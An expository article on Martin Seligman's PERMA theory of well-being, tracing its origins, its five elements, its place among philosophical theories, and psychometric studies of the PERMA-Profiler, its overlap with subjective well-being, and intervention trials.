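# Seligman's PERMA model of well-being and its use in judging whether lives and futures go well

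## What PERMA claims and how Seligman arrived at it

PERMA is a theory of well-being that the American psychologist Martin Seligman published in 2011. Well-being here means how well a life goes for the person living it. Seligman claims that it consists of five elements, whose initials give the theory its name: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Other psychologists have since built a questionnaire on this list, and some people use it as a checklist for judging lives, policies and possible futures. Evidence for the theory, the questionnaire or the checklist does not automatically support the other two.

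The theory belongs to positive psychology, a field that Seligman promoted in 1998 as president of the American Psychological Association. Psychologists had long focused on relieving misery, and Seligman urged them to also study what makes life worth living. The University of Pennsylvania's Positive Psychology Center, in *PERMA™ Theory of Well-Being and PERMA™ Workshops* (2026), describes the field as research into what helps people and their communities to thrive.

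### The 2002 theory and what replaced it

Seligman's first theory, in *Authentic Happiness* (2002), divided happiness into three things that people choose for their own sake: positive emotion, engagement and meaning. Seligman measured happiness by life satisfaction, with people rating their lives overall from 1 (terrible) to 10 (ideal). Under this theory, people with the most of all three should be the most satisfied, and the goal of positive psychology was to raise life satisfaction.

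Life satisfaction is also one part of an older model, subjective well-being, associated with Ed Diener. Martela and Sheldon (2019) list its three parts as life satisfaction, positive affect (pleasant feeling) and a lack of negative affect. In 2002 Seligman still used life satisfaction as the measure but denied that pleasure was the main way to raise it. In an article that year, he reported two early studies. Christopher Peterson of the University of Michigan asked 150 adult volunteers about pleasure, engagement and meaning in their lives. Engagement and meaning were associated with higher life satisfaction, and pleasure added nothing. Veronika Huta of McGill University beeped people at random seven times a day for a week and asked what they were doing. Activity aimed at growth and self-development predicted life satisfaction, but activity aimed at enjoyment did not.

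In 2005 Senia Maymin, a student in the first class of Penn's master's programme in applied positive psychology, objected that Seligman's 2002 theory was supposed to cover what humans choose but "omits success and mastery". People try to achieve, Maymin said, just for the sake of winning. In *Flourish* (2011), Seligman dates his rethinking of happiness to that moment.

Seligman makes two further complaints about the old theory in *Flourish*. First, most people take "happiness" to mean a cheerful mood, so critics could fairly accuse him of redefining the word to include engagement and meaning. Second, he writes that, averaged over many people, mood at the time of asking determines more than 70 percent of how they rate their life satisfaction. A government that relied on such ratings would favour people who are cheerful by temperament, and might build a circus where a library would do more for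 everyone else.

This last complaint fits poorly with the evidence from 2002. Seligman now says that life satisfaction "essentially measures cheerful mood", but in Peterson's and Huta's data, engagement and meaning predicted it and pleasure did not. Part of the conflict may be only apparent, since someone's mood while filling out a form is different from the amount of pleasure in their life. But Seligman also claims that life satisfaction takes no account of meaning or engagement, which is hard to reconcile with the two studies.

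Seligman (2011) compares the two theories side by side in the book excerpt posted on Penn's website. "Flourishing" in the last row means a high level of well-being across several parts of life.

| | Authentic happiness theory (2002) | Well-being theory, or PERMA (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Happiness | Well-being |
| Measure | Life satisfaction | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment |
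| Goal | More life satisfaction | More flourishing, through more of all five elements |

Seligman made a more basic change than adding two elements. In 2002, he defined happiness by a single measure, life satisfaction. He now compares well-being to the weather. Temperature, humidity, wind speed and air pressure all contribute to the weather, but none of them is the weather itself. In PERMA, life satisfaction is only one aspect of positive emotion.

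### The five elements

**Positive emotion** covers feelings such as pleasure, comfort, warmth and ecstasy. Seligman's example is a back rub he chose to have in the Minneapolis airport only because it felt good.

**Engagement** means flow, or complete absorption in a challenging activity. Seligman finds it in tournament bridge. According to the Positive Psychology Center, flow comes when a person's skills are just sufficient for the challenge, the goal is clear and feedback is immediate. Seligman believes that flow takes up all the attention that thinking and feeling would need. People asked what they are feeling during flow usually answer "nothing", and they call it fun only afterwards. This is the argument for separating engagement from positive emotion. Flow also has no effortless shortcuts, whereas pleasure has several, such as shopping, drugs and television.

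**Meaning** is belonging to and serving something that you believe is bigger than yourself, such as a family, a religion or a political party. Seligman sat through a six-year-old's "excruciating" piano recital out of parental duty, and because such duties help give a parent's life meaning. He finds no such meaning in bridge, and after a long tournament he looks in the mirror and worries about "fidgeting until I die". By 2026 the Positive Psychology Center had renamed this element "Meaning and Mattering". Mattering is the belief that other people value you and that you make a difference. The change is small, but it brings meaning closer to relationships, because much of mattering is being needed by other people.

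**Accomplishment** is the element that Maymin found missing, and Seligman again uses bridge as his example. Some experts are almost as pleased to lose as to win, provided they played well. Others play only to win. Losing devastates them even when they played well, they are happy to win ugly, and a few of them cheat. Seligman argues that these players aren't after positive emotion, since the stonier ones deny feeling anything when they win, or engagement, since a defeat would not then spoil the game so easily, or meaning, since bridge serves nothing larger than the self. He sees a similar pattern in some very rich people, whom he calls "accumulators", who build their lives around winning and part with their wealth only to win more.

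Seligman had the most trouble with **relationships**. Peterson, asked to sum up positive psychology in two words or fewer, answered "Other people", and nobody doubts that relationships matter to how a life goes. But every good relationship Seligman knows of also brings pleasure, engagement, meaning or accomplishment. He admits to not knowing whether people want relationships for themselves or for these benefits, and he knows of no experiment that would decide it. The argument in *Flourish* relies on evolution instead. Human brains grew large to handle social problems, and groups whose members felt love and loyalty beat groups whose members did not. On this account, evolution attached the four benefits to relationships so that people would pursue them. Even if that history is right, it leaves the question open, because an animal that evolved to enjoy company might seek company for the enjoyment.

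Seligman argues that well-being "cannot exist just in your own head". You can believe that you have good relationships, real achievements or a meaningful life and be wrong. Students may find an all-night dormitory conversation profound, then realise when sober that it was gibberish. Abraham Lincoln, who was deeply melancholic, may have judged his life meaningless, but Seligman thinks he would have been wrong. Positive emotion is purely subjective, because people who feel pleasure cannot be wrong about it. Seligman is inconsistent about engagement. In the British edition of *Flourish*, he says in one place that researchers can assess it only subjectively, and later in the same chapter that it has an objective component. In the excerpt on Penn's website, only meaning, relationships and accomplishment have one. The excerpt's version is easier to defend, though people who can judge their flow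 only in retrospect might misremember it.

### Three tests for an element

To count as an element, according to Seligman, a candidate must pass three tests:

1. Having it contributes to a person's well-being.
2. Many people seek it for itself, and not only as a route to another element.
3. Researchers can define it and measure it independently of the other elements.

The theory relies mainly on the own-sake test. Seligman describes the theory as one of "uncoerced choice", meaning that the five elements are what free people choose for their own sake. The test is fairly easy to pass, since the "many people" it refers to could be a minority, and Seligman (2018), in *PERMA and the building blocks of well-being*, grants that PERMA satisfies it only "modestly". It is hard to see how anyone could apply the contribution test without already having some idea of what well-being is, which the five elements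 were supposed to provide.

The tests also don't determine a unique list. *The Engine of Well-Being*, a 2012 paper by the psychologist Jayawickreme with Marie Forgeard and Seligman, appeared within a year of *Flourish* and states the same three conditions almost word for word. Its outcomes are positive relationships, accomplishment, engagement, meaningful activity and a new element, "authentic, autonomous behavior". The paper moves positive emotion to a different part of the model, among the inner states that influence what people choose.

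In PERMA, character strengths are ways to achieve well-being rather than elements of it. Positive psychologists recognise 24 of them, including kindness, courage, humour and integrity. In the 2002 theory, strengths supported engagement, because a person enters flow by using their highest strengths to meet their highest challenges. In PERMA they support all five elements, so using them should also bring more positive emotion, meaning and accomplishment, and better relationships.

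### The argument from parenthood

Seligman's main example of why happiness can't be the single goal is that people choose to have children. He writes that it is "well established" that couples with children are on average less happy and less satisfied with life than childless couples. If people still have children, either they are massively deluded about how much satisfaction children will bring, or they choose by some additional measure. Seligman favours the second explanation and argues that people also value meaning and relationships. He applies the same reasoning to the care of ageing parents, whom people would abandon if they were interested only in their own future happiness.

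The argument depends on ruling out delusion, which Seligman doesn't do. In *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?*, Apostolou, Sullman and colleagues (2026) cite a review that found the belief that children bring happiness nearly everywhere in the world, and a study of Greek-speaking parents in which over 97 percent endorsed love and other positive emotions as an advantage of having children. They suggest that parents feel intense joy at events such as a graduation, and that this joy soon fades but is easily remembered when someone asks what is good about having children. They had no data to test this. If they are right, though, a person who cared only about happiness could still choose to have children, mistakenly expecting to be happier.

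People also don't always choose what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good even if it is an open question whether it is good for the giver. Someone may nurse a dying parent out of duty, even though it makes their own life much harder, and Seligman gives duty as a reason for attending the piano recital. Such cases count against psychological hedonism, the view that people always act to get the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, but not against evaluative hedonism, the view that a person's well-being consists in that balance. An evaluative hedonist can agree that parents choose to have children for the sake of meaning, and add that some of them are worse off for it.

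The premise about parents' satisfaction has not held up well either. Hudde and Jacob (2025), in *Parenthood in Europe*, analysed survey answers from more than 43,000 people in 30 countries and found that the link between having children at home and life satisfaction varied with gender and circumstances. It tended to be more negative for parents in harder conditions. According to a report on the study by the German news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft (2025), mothers of low socio-economic status were less satisfied than childless women of the same status. But in the Nordic countries, parents were more satisfied than non-parents. Having children at home was linked to a greater sense of meaning for both women and men, regardless of country.

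Apostolou and colleagues compared parents and non-parents among 5,556 people in ten countries. Before any adjustment, parents' average life satisfaction was slightly higher, at 4.41 versus 4.20 on a seven-point scale. The difference nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, sex and having a partner, which is more common among parents. Parents still reported somewhat more meaning, but in the separate national samples that difference was statistically significant only in Greece. Because these were convenience samples, the results generalize less well to whole populations than those of Hudde and Jacob's survey.

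The link between parenthood and well-being also depends on age and timing. *Parenthood and Women's Subjective Well-being in a Low-income, High-fertility Context* summarises research that found that parents' well-being in Britain and Germany rises in anticipation of a birth and during the first year, then on average returns to its earlier level. Pollmann-Schult (2025), in *Parenthood and life satisfaction in older age*, studied 114,513 Europeans aged 60 and over and found that parents' life satisfaction compared better with that of non-parents in countries with stronger social expectations to have children.

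So parents are not reliably less satisfied, which removes much of the puzzle that Seligman began with. But meaning and life satisfaction can still relate differently to the same part of life, and a survey that measured only satisfaction would miss the greater meaning that parents find. Children may not cause this extra meaning, because people who already find life meaningful may be more inclined to have them.

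### PERMA among the philosophers' theories

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what you want. Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them.

Seligman once claimed to have combined all three theories. Seligman and Royzman (2003) matched the elements of the 2002 theory to them: positive emotion to hedonism, engagement to desire theory and meaning to the objective list. They also criticized each theory on its own. They argued that hedonists cannot make sense of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who lived with much misery but whose last words were that his life had been wonderful. Desire theorists must approve of a life spent collecting china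 tea cups if that is what the collector wants, and objective list theorists leave out how the person feels.

PERMA differs from hedonism. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you lay unaware that you were plugged in. You could have all the positive emotion you wanted, and probably flow as well, but no real achievements or friends. On Seligman's account, your life would therefore lack things that matter to well-being, however good it felt. A desire theorist can agree, since you wanted to write the novel and have not written it.

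PERMA is harder to distinguish from a desire theory, because "chosen for its own sake" sounds like a test of desire. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) separates theories that list what is good for people from theories that explain why those things are good. Fletcher compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, with divine command theory, which explains what makes an act wrong. PERMA is a list. It would rest on a desire theory if Seligman meant that the five elements are good because people want them, but it need not if people's choices are only evidence of what is good.

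In practice, PERMA works like an objective list. A desire theorist would say that friends add nothing to the life of a recluse who has never wanted company. But Seligman's test depends only on what many people pursue, so relationships count as an element of everyone's well-being, including the recluse's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly mentions PERMA alongside objective list theories. Fletcher's own list consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. About half of it overlaps with PERMA, but it adds virtue and self-respect and leaves out engagement and meaning.

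Seligman would partly resist the label. The Positive Psychology Center says that people draw on the five elements to varying degrees, that a good life for one person may not suit another, and that positive psychology is "descriptive, not prescriptive". *Flourish* likewise includes the achieving life without recommending it. But saying that something contributes to well-being already implies that it is good for people, and Seligman wants schools and governments to produce more well-being.

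In 2003 Seligman and Royzman thought it obvious that owning the world's largest collection of tea cups would not add up to much of a happy life, however badly the collector wanted it. In 2011 Seligman used accumulators, people who want to die with the most toys, as part of his evidence that accomplishment belongs in PERMA. If winning for its own sake adds to their well-being, it should also add to the well-being of a collector who set out to own more tea cups than anyone else. If the tea cups add nothing, then choosing something for its own sake isn't enough to make it good for you, and Seligman needs another reason to include accomplishment.

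## How the PERMA-Profiler measures the five elements

To pass Seligman's third test, each element must be measurable independently of the others. The most widely used attempt to measure all five is the PERMA-Profiler, a 23-question survey by Julie Butler of the University of Pennsylvania and Margaret Kern of the University of Melbourne. *The PERMA-Profiler* (Butler and Kern, 2016) describes how they built and tested it.

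### From 700 questions to 23

Butler and Kern began by dividing each element into narrower parts. They divided meaning, for example, into a sense of direction, a sense of worth, and a connection to something bigger than oneself. They then gathered over 700 questions, some from existing surveys and some they wrote themselves. After they removed duplicates, three experts in positive psychology judged how relevant each remaining question seemed. Butler and Kern dropped any question on which the experts disagreed and kept 109.

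Butler and Kern put these questions into a longer survey on Seligman's Authentic Happiness website, and 3,751 visitors answered enough of it to be useful. They then discarded questions about the past week, because they wanted to measure something more stable than mood, and negatively worded questions, because not being sad is different from being joyful. To choose among the remaining 70, they split the respondents randomly into two halves and, for each half, had a statistical program sort the questions into groups. They told the program to find five groups because Seligman's theory has five elements. They looked for questions that landed in the same group both times and picked three per element, the fewest that would let them estimate how reliable each score was.

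Two more samples brought the number of people in the development studies to 7,188. Butler and Kern then added eight questions: three on negative emotion, three on physical health, one on loneliness and one on overall happiness. They tested the final version on another 31,966 people in eight samples.

The final PERMA-Profiler leaves out parts of Seligman's theory. Its three meaning questions cover purpose, worth and a sense of direction, but not serving something bigger than yourself, so a bridge player who lives for tournaments could score highly on all three. The accomplishment questions cover making progress towards goals, achieving them and handling responsibilities, which differs from winning for its own sake.

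### Scoring and a worked example

Respondents answer every question on a scale from 0 to 10. Each element's score is the average of its three answers. The overall score is the average of 16 answers, the 15 about PERMA and one about happiness. Negative emotion, loneliness and health have separate scores, so frequent anxiety or loneliness doesn't directly lower the overall score.

Suppose someone gets the scores in the last column below and answers 6 to the happiness question. The averages come from Butler and Kern's 31,966 test respondents. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around the average.

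| Element | One of its three questions | Average (SD) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | "In general, how often do you feel joyful?" | 6.69 (1.97) | 6 |
| Engagement | "How often do you become absorbed in what you are doing?" | 7.25 (1.71) | 8 |
| Relationships | "To what extent do you feel loved?" | 6.90 (2.15) | 4 |
| Meaning | "In general, to what extent do you lead a purposeful and meaningful life?" | 7.06 (2.17) | 7 |
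| Accomplishment | "How often are you able to handle your responsibilities?" | 7.21 (1.78) | 7 |

Each element counts three times and happiness once:

(3×6 + 3×8 + 3×4 + 3×7 + 3×7 + 6) / 16 = 102 / 16 ≈ 6.4

The average overall score is 7.02 (SD 1.66), so this person is only about 0.4 SD below average. But their relationships score is 1.35 SD below average, in the bottom quarter of respondents. The overall score doesn't show this, which is why Butler and Kern advise reporting the whole profile instead of one number.

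Butler and Kern, who developed the PERMA-Profiler, don't recommend an ideal profile, because different profiles may suit different people at different times. A low relationships score might prompt someone to look at their social life, but it doesn't prove that they need more friends. The overall score fits less well with this caution, since it gives all five elements equal weight for everyone.

### Reliability, and the trouble with engagement

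Averaging three answers makes most sense if the questions measure the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability. Alpha is close to 1 when people who score high on one question also score high on the others. A common minimum is .70. In Butler and Kern's combined test samples, alpha ranged from .72 for engagement to .90 for meaning.

Engagement has mostly done worse since then. Karabacak Çelik (2025), in *A Reliability Generalization Meta-analysis of the PERMA-Profiler*, pooled 71 alphas from earlier studies and found that engagement was the only element below .70. Jourdan, Serrand and colleagues (2026), in *PERMA-Profiler as a multidimensional measure of well-being in a French context*, surveyed 612 French adults and got an alpha for engagement of just .53. Alzeiby, Alsukah and colleagues (2025), in *PERMA Well-Being Model and Profiler*, got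 .54 from 2,927 adults in Saudi Arabia. (Their abstract gives .79, but that figure matches engagement's correlation with the overall score, not its alpha.)

In a recent exception, *Reliability and validity of a Chinese version of PERMA-Profiler for left-behind children* (Ren and Li, 2026), engagement did as well as the other elements. Ren and Li surveyed 802 rural children aged 8 to 12 with at least one parent working away in a city. They cut the scale to five options because children in a trial run hesitated between neighbouring numbers such as 6 and 7.

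| Element | Butler and Kern | Karabacak Çelik, pooled | Jourdan and colleagues, France | Alzeiby and colleagues, Saudi Arabia | Ren and Li, rural China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | .88 | .86 | .87 | .83 | .78 |
| Engagement | .72 | .66 | .53 | .54 | .80 |
| Relationships | .82 | .80 | .78 | .67 | .80 |
| Meaning | .90 | .86 | .91 | .84 | .79 |
| Accomplishment | .79 | .78 | .68 | .65 | .78 |

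Butler and Kern deliberately accepted somewhat lower alphas so that each element would have three different questions rather than three near-copies of one. But the engagement questions, which are about being absorbed, feeling "excited and interested in things", and losing track of time, may be too different. In the combined test data, the question about excitement and interest was the most closely related to the trait behind all three (.86, where 1 is the maximum), followed by absorption (.64) and losing track of time (.46). The measure therefore depends most on a question about a feeling, which is awkward because it is meant to measure flow, in which people supposedly feel nothing.

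Jourdan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that engagement depends on the situation and so varies more between occasions. That could explain why engagement scores are less stable over time, but the mix of questions is a more likely cause of the low alphas, because people answer all three questions in one sitting.

Researchers check stability by giving the same people the survey twice. When 1,073 of Butler and Kern's respondents repeated it after about two weeks, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from .78 for engagement to .86 for meaning. Among 1,372 website users who retook it when they chose, typically after seven weeks, the correlations were .61 to .68. Some of that drop may reflect real changes in the users' lives.

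Jourdan and colleagues also estimated that one person's score on any element must change by about 2 points before the change exceeds measurement error. If the person in the example joined a choir and their relationships score rose from 4 to 5.5, the rise could be measurement error alone. Averages over large groups can reveal much smaller changes.

### Do the answers form five groups?

Factor analysis is a way to find which answers are correlated and may share a cause. If people who feel loved also tend to be satisfied with their relationships, a common trait, or factor, may explain both answers. Researchers derive the groups of related answers from the data in an exploratory analysis, whereas in a confirmatory analysis they specify the groups in advance and check how well this grouping reproduces the correlations in the data.

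Butler and Kern tested their five-factor model with confirmatory analyses. They used the RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, and considered a value of .06 or less acceptable if the result on a second measure was also good. The model's RMSEA was .055 in a development sample of 3,029 people, but .064 in the combined test samples and as high as .107 in one small student sample. The combined result is acceptable under the looser limit of .08 that Jourdan and colleagues use. But Butler and Kern report no results for a model with fewer factors, which might have fitted about as well.

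The same analysis produces latent correlations, which are estimates of how strongly the underlying traits are related once measurement error is removed. Random error makes two scores look less related than the traits behind them. A simple correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Meaning and accomplishment scores correlate at .78, and their alphas are .90 and .79:

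.78 / √(.90 × .79) ≈ .93

Butler and Kern's model gives a similar figure, .91. People who score high on one of these elements are very likely to score high on the other. This may be partly because the questions are worded similarly, since having a sense of direction in life is close to making progress towards your goals. Even the lowest latent correlation, between relationships and accomplishment, is .64.

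An earlier school study shows how much the choice of questions can matter. In *A multidimensional approach to measuring well-being in students*, Kern, Waters and colleagues (2015) analysed answers from 516 boys aged 13 to 18 at a private school in Adelaide, Australia. The questions came from the school's own well-being survey, not the Profiler. An exploratory analysis recovered positive emotion, engagement, relationships and accomplishment, but not meaning, whose two questions grouped with those about relationships.

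Kern and colleagues offer two explanations: two questions may be too few to form a group, or teenagers may find much of their meaning in other people. *Psychometric Properties of PERMA Profiler Scale in Argentinian Adolescents* (Waigel and Lemos, 2023) provides some support for the first. In its sample of 421 adolescents, a five-factor model including meaning fitted reasonably well. But Waigel and Lemos specified the five groups in advance, which is an easier test than deriving the groups from the answers.

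The French study shows the same difference within one set of data. When Jourdan and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis on half of their sample, a standard method for choosing the number of factors suggested three. In the other half, the five-factor model had an RMSEA of .064, against .096 for three factors and .107 for one. They chose five, partly because the third factor in the three-factor model made little sense, since only the question about losing track of time clearly belonged to it.

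Ren and Li's five-factor model also fitted well, with an RMSEA of .057. Alzeiby and colleagues say their Saudi data support five factors too, but they ran a different test. They took the five element scores as given and showed that a single well-being factor could account for the correlations among them. This is evidence that the elements have a lot in common, but it doesn't show whether the 15 questions fall into five groups.

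Other researchers have not found five groups. In *A PERMA model approach to well-being* (2024), a study of 502 high-school students in Qatar, the five-factor model fitted poorly, and a one-factor model worked after some adjustments. In *The Chinese version of the PERMA profiler* (2025), the 15 questions formed two groups, positive experience and self-actualization. *Rethinking the PERMA-Profiler* (2025) reanalysed answers from 2,337 people from several cultures with a stricter method. It did not reproduce the five factors and raised doubts about whether the answers should be averaged at all. It also found that 84 percent of answers were between 5 and 10, so the bottom of the scale does little to distinguish people.

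The five-group model often fits acceptably when researchers specify it in advance, but the answers don't reliably fall into five groups on their own. This is weaker support than Seligman's third test seems to require.

### Who answered, and what they could know

About 89 percent of the people who tested the final survey came through the Authentic Happiness website or an advertisement on it. People who seek out a website about happiness and volunteer for a survey there may differ from others in how happy they are or how much they think about happiness. The averages in the worked example therefore describe this group, not the general population.

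Butler and Kern deliberately measure only "the subjective side", even of the three elements that Seligman considers partly objective. If Lincoln had mistakenly given himself a 2 for meaning, the Profiler would have recorded a low level of meaning. Someone who wrongly believes that their friends love them would get the same relationships score as someone who is right. A larger and more representative sample would not fix this problem.

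Butler and Kern have a reasonable case for asking people about their own sense of accomplishment. Awards and income depend partly on luck and opportunity, and a mother who raises a loving family may have achieved a great deal without winning an award. But a feeling of accomplishment can be a poor guide to performance. In their data, accomplishment scores correlated at .65 with self-efficacy, or confidence in one's own abilities. Among 293 employees of an online company, the scores correlated at only .19 with work performance, even though the employees rated their own performance.

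## Whether the five elements are separate and whether building them helps

The Profiler records only how people see their own lives, so it may add little to older surveys that ask people how happy and satisfied they are. In *Measuring well-being*, Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017) compared PERMA with Diener's three-part model of subjective well-being (SWB) and concluded that both capture the same type of well-being. Seligman accepted their numbers but denied that they count against PERMA.

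### PERMA and subjective well-being

Goodman and colleagues recruited 517 American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants filled out the PERMA-Profiler, along with a five-question survey of life satisfaction and a survey of 24 character strengths. The researchers measured the emotional side of subjective well-being (SWB) with the Profiler's extra questions about happiness and negative emotion.

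The researchers first ran a confirmatory factor analysis with one general trait behind the three subjective well-being (SWB) scores and another behind the five PERMA scores. The latent correlation between the two traits was .98. Some of this could come from overlap, since both models include positive emotion. The correlation was still .94 when the researchers counted positive emotion as part of SWB instead of PERMA, and .95 when they dropped both positive emotion and happiness.

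The two traits also had almost the same correlations with character strengths. Even with a correlation of .98 between them, their correlations with a given strength could have differed by as much as .2, but the differences averaged .02. The largest difference was for self-regulation, which correlated at .15 with PERMA and .08 with SWB.

If PERMA and SWB were different types of well-being, some people should be high on one and low on the other. Goodman and colleagues used a statistical program to look for such groups, and settled on three that differed only in level. About 28.6 percent of participants were low on everything, 51.5 percent were in the middle and 19.9 percent were high. This is weaker evidence against two types than it seems, because the researchers had the program treat scores within each group as unrelated, so a general tendency to score high or low could only appear as groups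 at different levels. Group averages also hide people with uneven scores, like the person in the worked example with high engagement and low relationships.

Goodman and colleagues' last analysis complicates their conclusion. Their confirmatory analyses allowed each score to belong to only one trait, which can inflate the correlation between traits, so they ran a freer analysis with two traits in which every score could relate to both. Life satisfaction, happiness, positive and negative emotion, and relationships went with the first trait, while engagement, meaning and accomplishment went with the second, so the scores didn't divide into SWB and PERMA.

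The two traits in this freer analysis correlated at .85, so they share about 72 percent of their variation, compared with 96 percent at .98. That leaves some room for people to be absorbed in purposeful, successful work without being especially happy or well loved. The freer model also fitted better than a single trait, with an RMSEA of .06 against .10. It produced an impossible value for happiness, which can happen when a model includes too many traits, but when the researchers removed happiness, the problem disappeared and the correlation was .86.

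Goodman and colleagues describe well-being as one general trait with distinct facets, so they don't claim that the five elements are identical. The correlations between individual scores averaged .61 in size. They also object that Seligman gives no good reason for choosing these five facets over others. They cite a 2016 review by Linton and colleagues, who found 196 facets of well-being in 99 questionnaires, from which one could make 2,289,653,184 different lists of five. That number is a weaker objection than it seems, because the same arithmetic gives 1,235,780 lists of three, and nobody takes that as an argument against Diener's three-part model.

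Todd Kashdan, one of the study's authors, wrote more bluntly in a popular article, *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?* (The Creativity Post), that a correlation of .98 suggests "zero differences" and that it was premature to use PERMA measures in research or to evaluate programmes. He said the framework might still be useful for starting conversations.

### Seligman's reply

Seligman answered in 2018 that he had never proposed a new kind of well-being. He described the five elements as the building blocks of well-being, so they would be expected to correlate with it overall. He asks readers to imagine 517 baseball fans who rate pitchers overall and on their fastballs, curveballs and knuckleballs. Suppose a combination of the three pitch ratings correlates at .98 with the overall rating, and the three correlate at about .61 with each other. Seligman would conclude that these pitches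 are elements of pitching, and that pitchers who are good at one tend to be good at the others.

Seligman says that telling clients to be more satisfied with their lives doesn't help them, just as it doesn't help players when a coach ignores the separate pitches and can only tell them to "pitch well". A practitioner who thinks in terms of elements can suggest something specific, such as visiting someone to thank them or writing down three things that went well.

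Seligman also explains how the elements could correlate without being the same thing. People who feel good about their lives may rate every part of them favourably, which psychologists call a halo effect. One element may help cause another, as when people who find their work meaningful accomplish more. Or two elements may share a cause. For example, a warm childhood could improve both relationships and mood.

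He then expands the three tests from *Flourish* into six criteria for a good list, and judges PERMA by each of them.

| Criterion | Seligman's verdict on PERMA |
|---|---|
| The elements contribute to well-being | The .98 correlation "strongly confirms" it |
| Many people pursue each element for its own sake | Modestly satisfied |
| The list is exclusive and exhaustive | Perhaps exclusive, but "certainly not exhaustive" |
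| The elements lead to specific interventions that build each element and SWB | Modestly satisfied |
| The list is short | Five "does rather better than 196" |
| People can define and measure each element independently | Satisfied, although the measures correlate strongly |

The first verdict is too favorable, because a high correlation between two things doesn't show that one is part of the other. The pitching analogy works because everyone already knows that a curveball is a kind of pitch. Fans' ratings of a pitcher's confidence might correlate just as well with their overall rating, but confidence isn't a pitch. Similarly, Goodman and colleagues cite research by Coffey and others that found a latent correlation of .92 between PERMA and vitality, which isn't one of the five elements.

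Seligman also concedes that SWB is probably the "useful final common path" of the elements. He writes that the .98 correlation convinced him of this, and that it confirms the economist Richard Layard's theory that well-being is simply happiness. He had previously worried that well-being might have no single indicator. In 2011, Forgeard, Jayawickreme and colleagues, including Seligman, recommended measuring it with a wide range of subjective and objective indicators, much as a car has a speedometer and a fuel gauge.

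The concession is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Flourish* that well-being "cannot exist just in your own head", because SWB exists only there. If Lincoln was miserable and dissatisfied, his SWB was low, however meaningful his life was. Goodman and colleagues' data can't justify the change either, because they didn't measure anyone's actual friendships or achievements. Seligman himself wants researchers to have a husband rate the marriage and a boss rate the accomplishments, and he expects this would lower the correlations. He also says that SWB is a convenient first approximation, and he may mean only that. If so, he should not have endorsed Layard's theory based on self-ratings.

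Subjective well-being (SWB) may not be a single thing either. The blog Replication Index argues that the parts of SWB come from different philosophical traditions and need separate measures. For example, people can be satisfied with a life that often feels bad.

### Does a high correlation make the elements redundant?

People with long arms usually have long legs, but a tailor still measures both. When two things are highly correlated across people, you can often predict one from the other, but they may still be different things and may not be equally valuable.

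The .98 figure reflects only what the five PERMA scores have in common, not what is specific to each one. In Goodman and colleagues' data, the meaning score correlated at .69 with life satisfaction, and the engagement score at only .38. Correcting the engagement figure for measurement error raises it to about .52, still far below .98.

Aspects of well-being that usually go together can diverge when circumstances change, as meaning and life satisfaction do for some parents. Martela and Sheldon cite research in which indicators of well-being reacted differently to the same conditions and interventions.

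Merritt, Heshmati and colleagues (2023), in *Web of well-being*, argue that factor analysis is the wrong tool for PERMA. Factor analysis attributes correlated scores to a common trait, whereas a network model links scores directly, typically when two remain related after accounting for all the others. Network models suit the idea that good relationships make life more meaningful and that meaning helps people accomplish things. Merritt and colleagues replicated Goodman and colleagues' work and then fitted a network to PERMA and two additional components. They concluded that PERMA and subjective well-being measure the same type of well-being but have distinct components. Rombaoa (2022), in *Factors and Networks of Well-Being in Emerging Adults*, also found that the two models correlated highly in a factor analysis of students' scores but formed separate networks.

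Whether PERMA looks distinct depends partly on the statistical model. The network results weaken the case for treating the elements as interchangeable, but we can't tell from links of this kind which element influences which, or whether something outside the network influences both.

Scoring the five elements separately has so far added little to prediction. Jourdan and colleagues used PERMA to predict outcomes such as anxiety, depression and loneliness in their French sample. The overall score, together with age, gender and education, explained between 23 and 67 percent of the variation, depending on the outcome. Replacing the overall score with the five separate scores raised the top of that range to only 69 percent.

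In *Which character strengths may build organizational well-being?*, Casali and Feraco (2024) found that 21 of the 24 character strengths correlated more strongly with PERMA than with life satisfaction among 5,487 employees. But the differences were slight, and they used a workplace version of PERMA with four added building blocks. They also compared this version with life satisfaction alone, so their result doesn't contradict Goodman and colleagues' comparison with the whole of subjective well-being (SWB).

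### Does working on one element raise that element?

Seligman suggests that a better test than correlating more questionnaires would be to try to build one element and see whether it rises more than the others. He asks, for example, whether building patience would increase engagement without much effect on meaning. In 2018 he thought little was known about this.

The closest experiment to a test of whether building the elements helps is *Positive Psychology Interventions Addressing Pleasure, Engagement, Meaning, Positive Relationships, and Accomplishment* (Gander, Proyer and Ruch, 2016). The researchers randomly assigned 1,624 German-speaking adults to seven groups. Five of the groups were each given a different element, and every evening for a week their members wrote down three things from their day that related to it. The relationships group, for example, described positive experiences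 with other people. A sixth group wrote down one thing for each element, and a placebo group described an early childhood memory. The researchers measured happiness and depressive symptoms before the week, right after it, and one, three and six months later.

Among the 1,359 people who did their exercise, all six PERMA groups were happier than the placebo group over the follow-up period as a whole, but the effects were tiny. On a five-point happiness scale, the PERMA groups gained between .06 and .09 points by the end of the week, against .01 for the placebo group, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Gander and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance when the result goes in the expected direction.

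After six months, only the pleasure and accomplishment groups were still significantly happier than the placebo group. The group that worked on all five elements did no better than the others. The results for depressive symptoms varied more. The relationships exercise had the largest effect, and the accomplishment exercise had no significant effect over the whole period.

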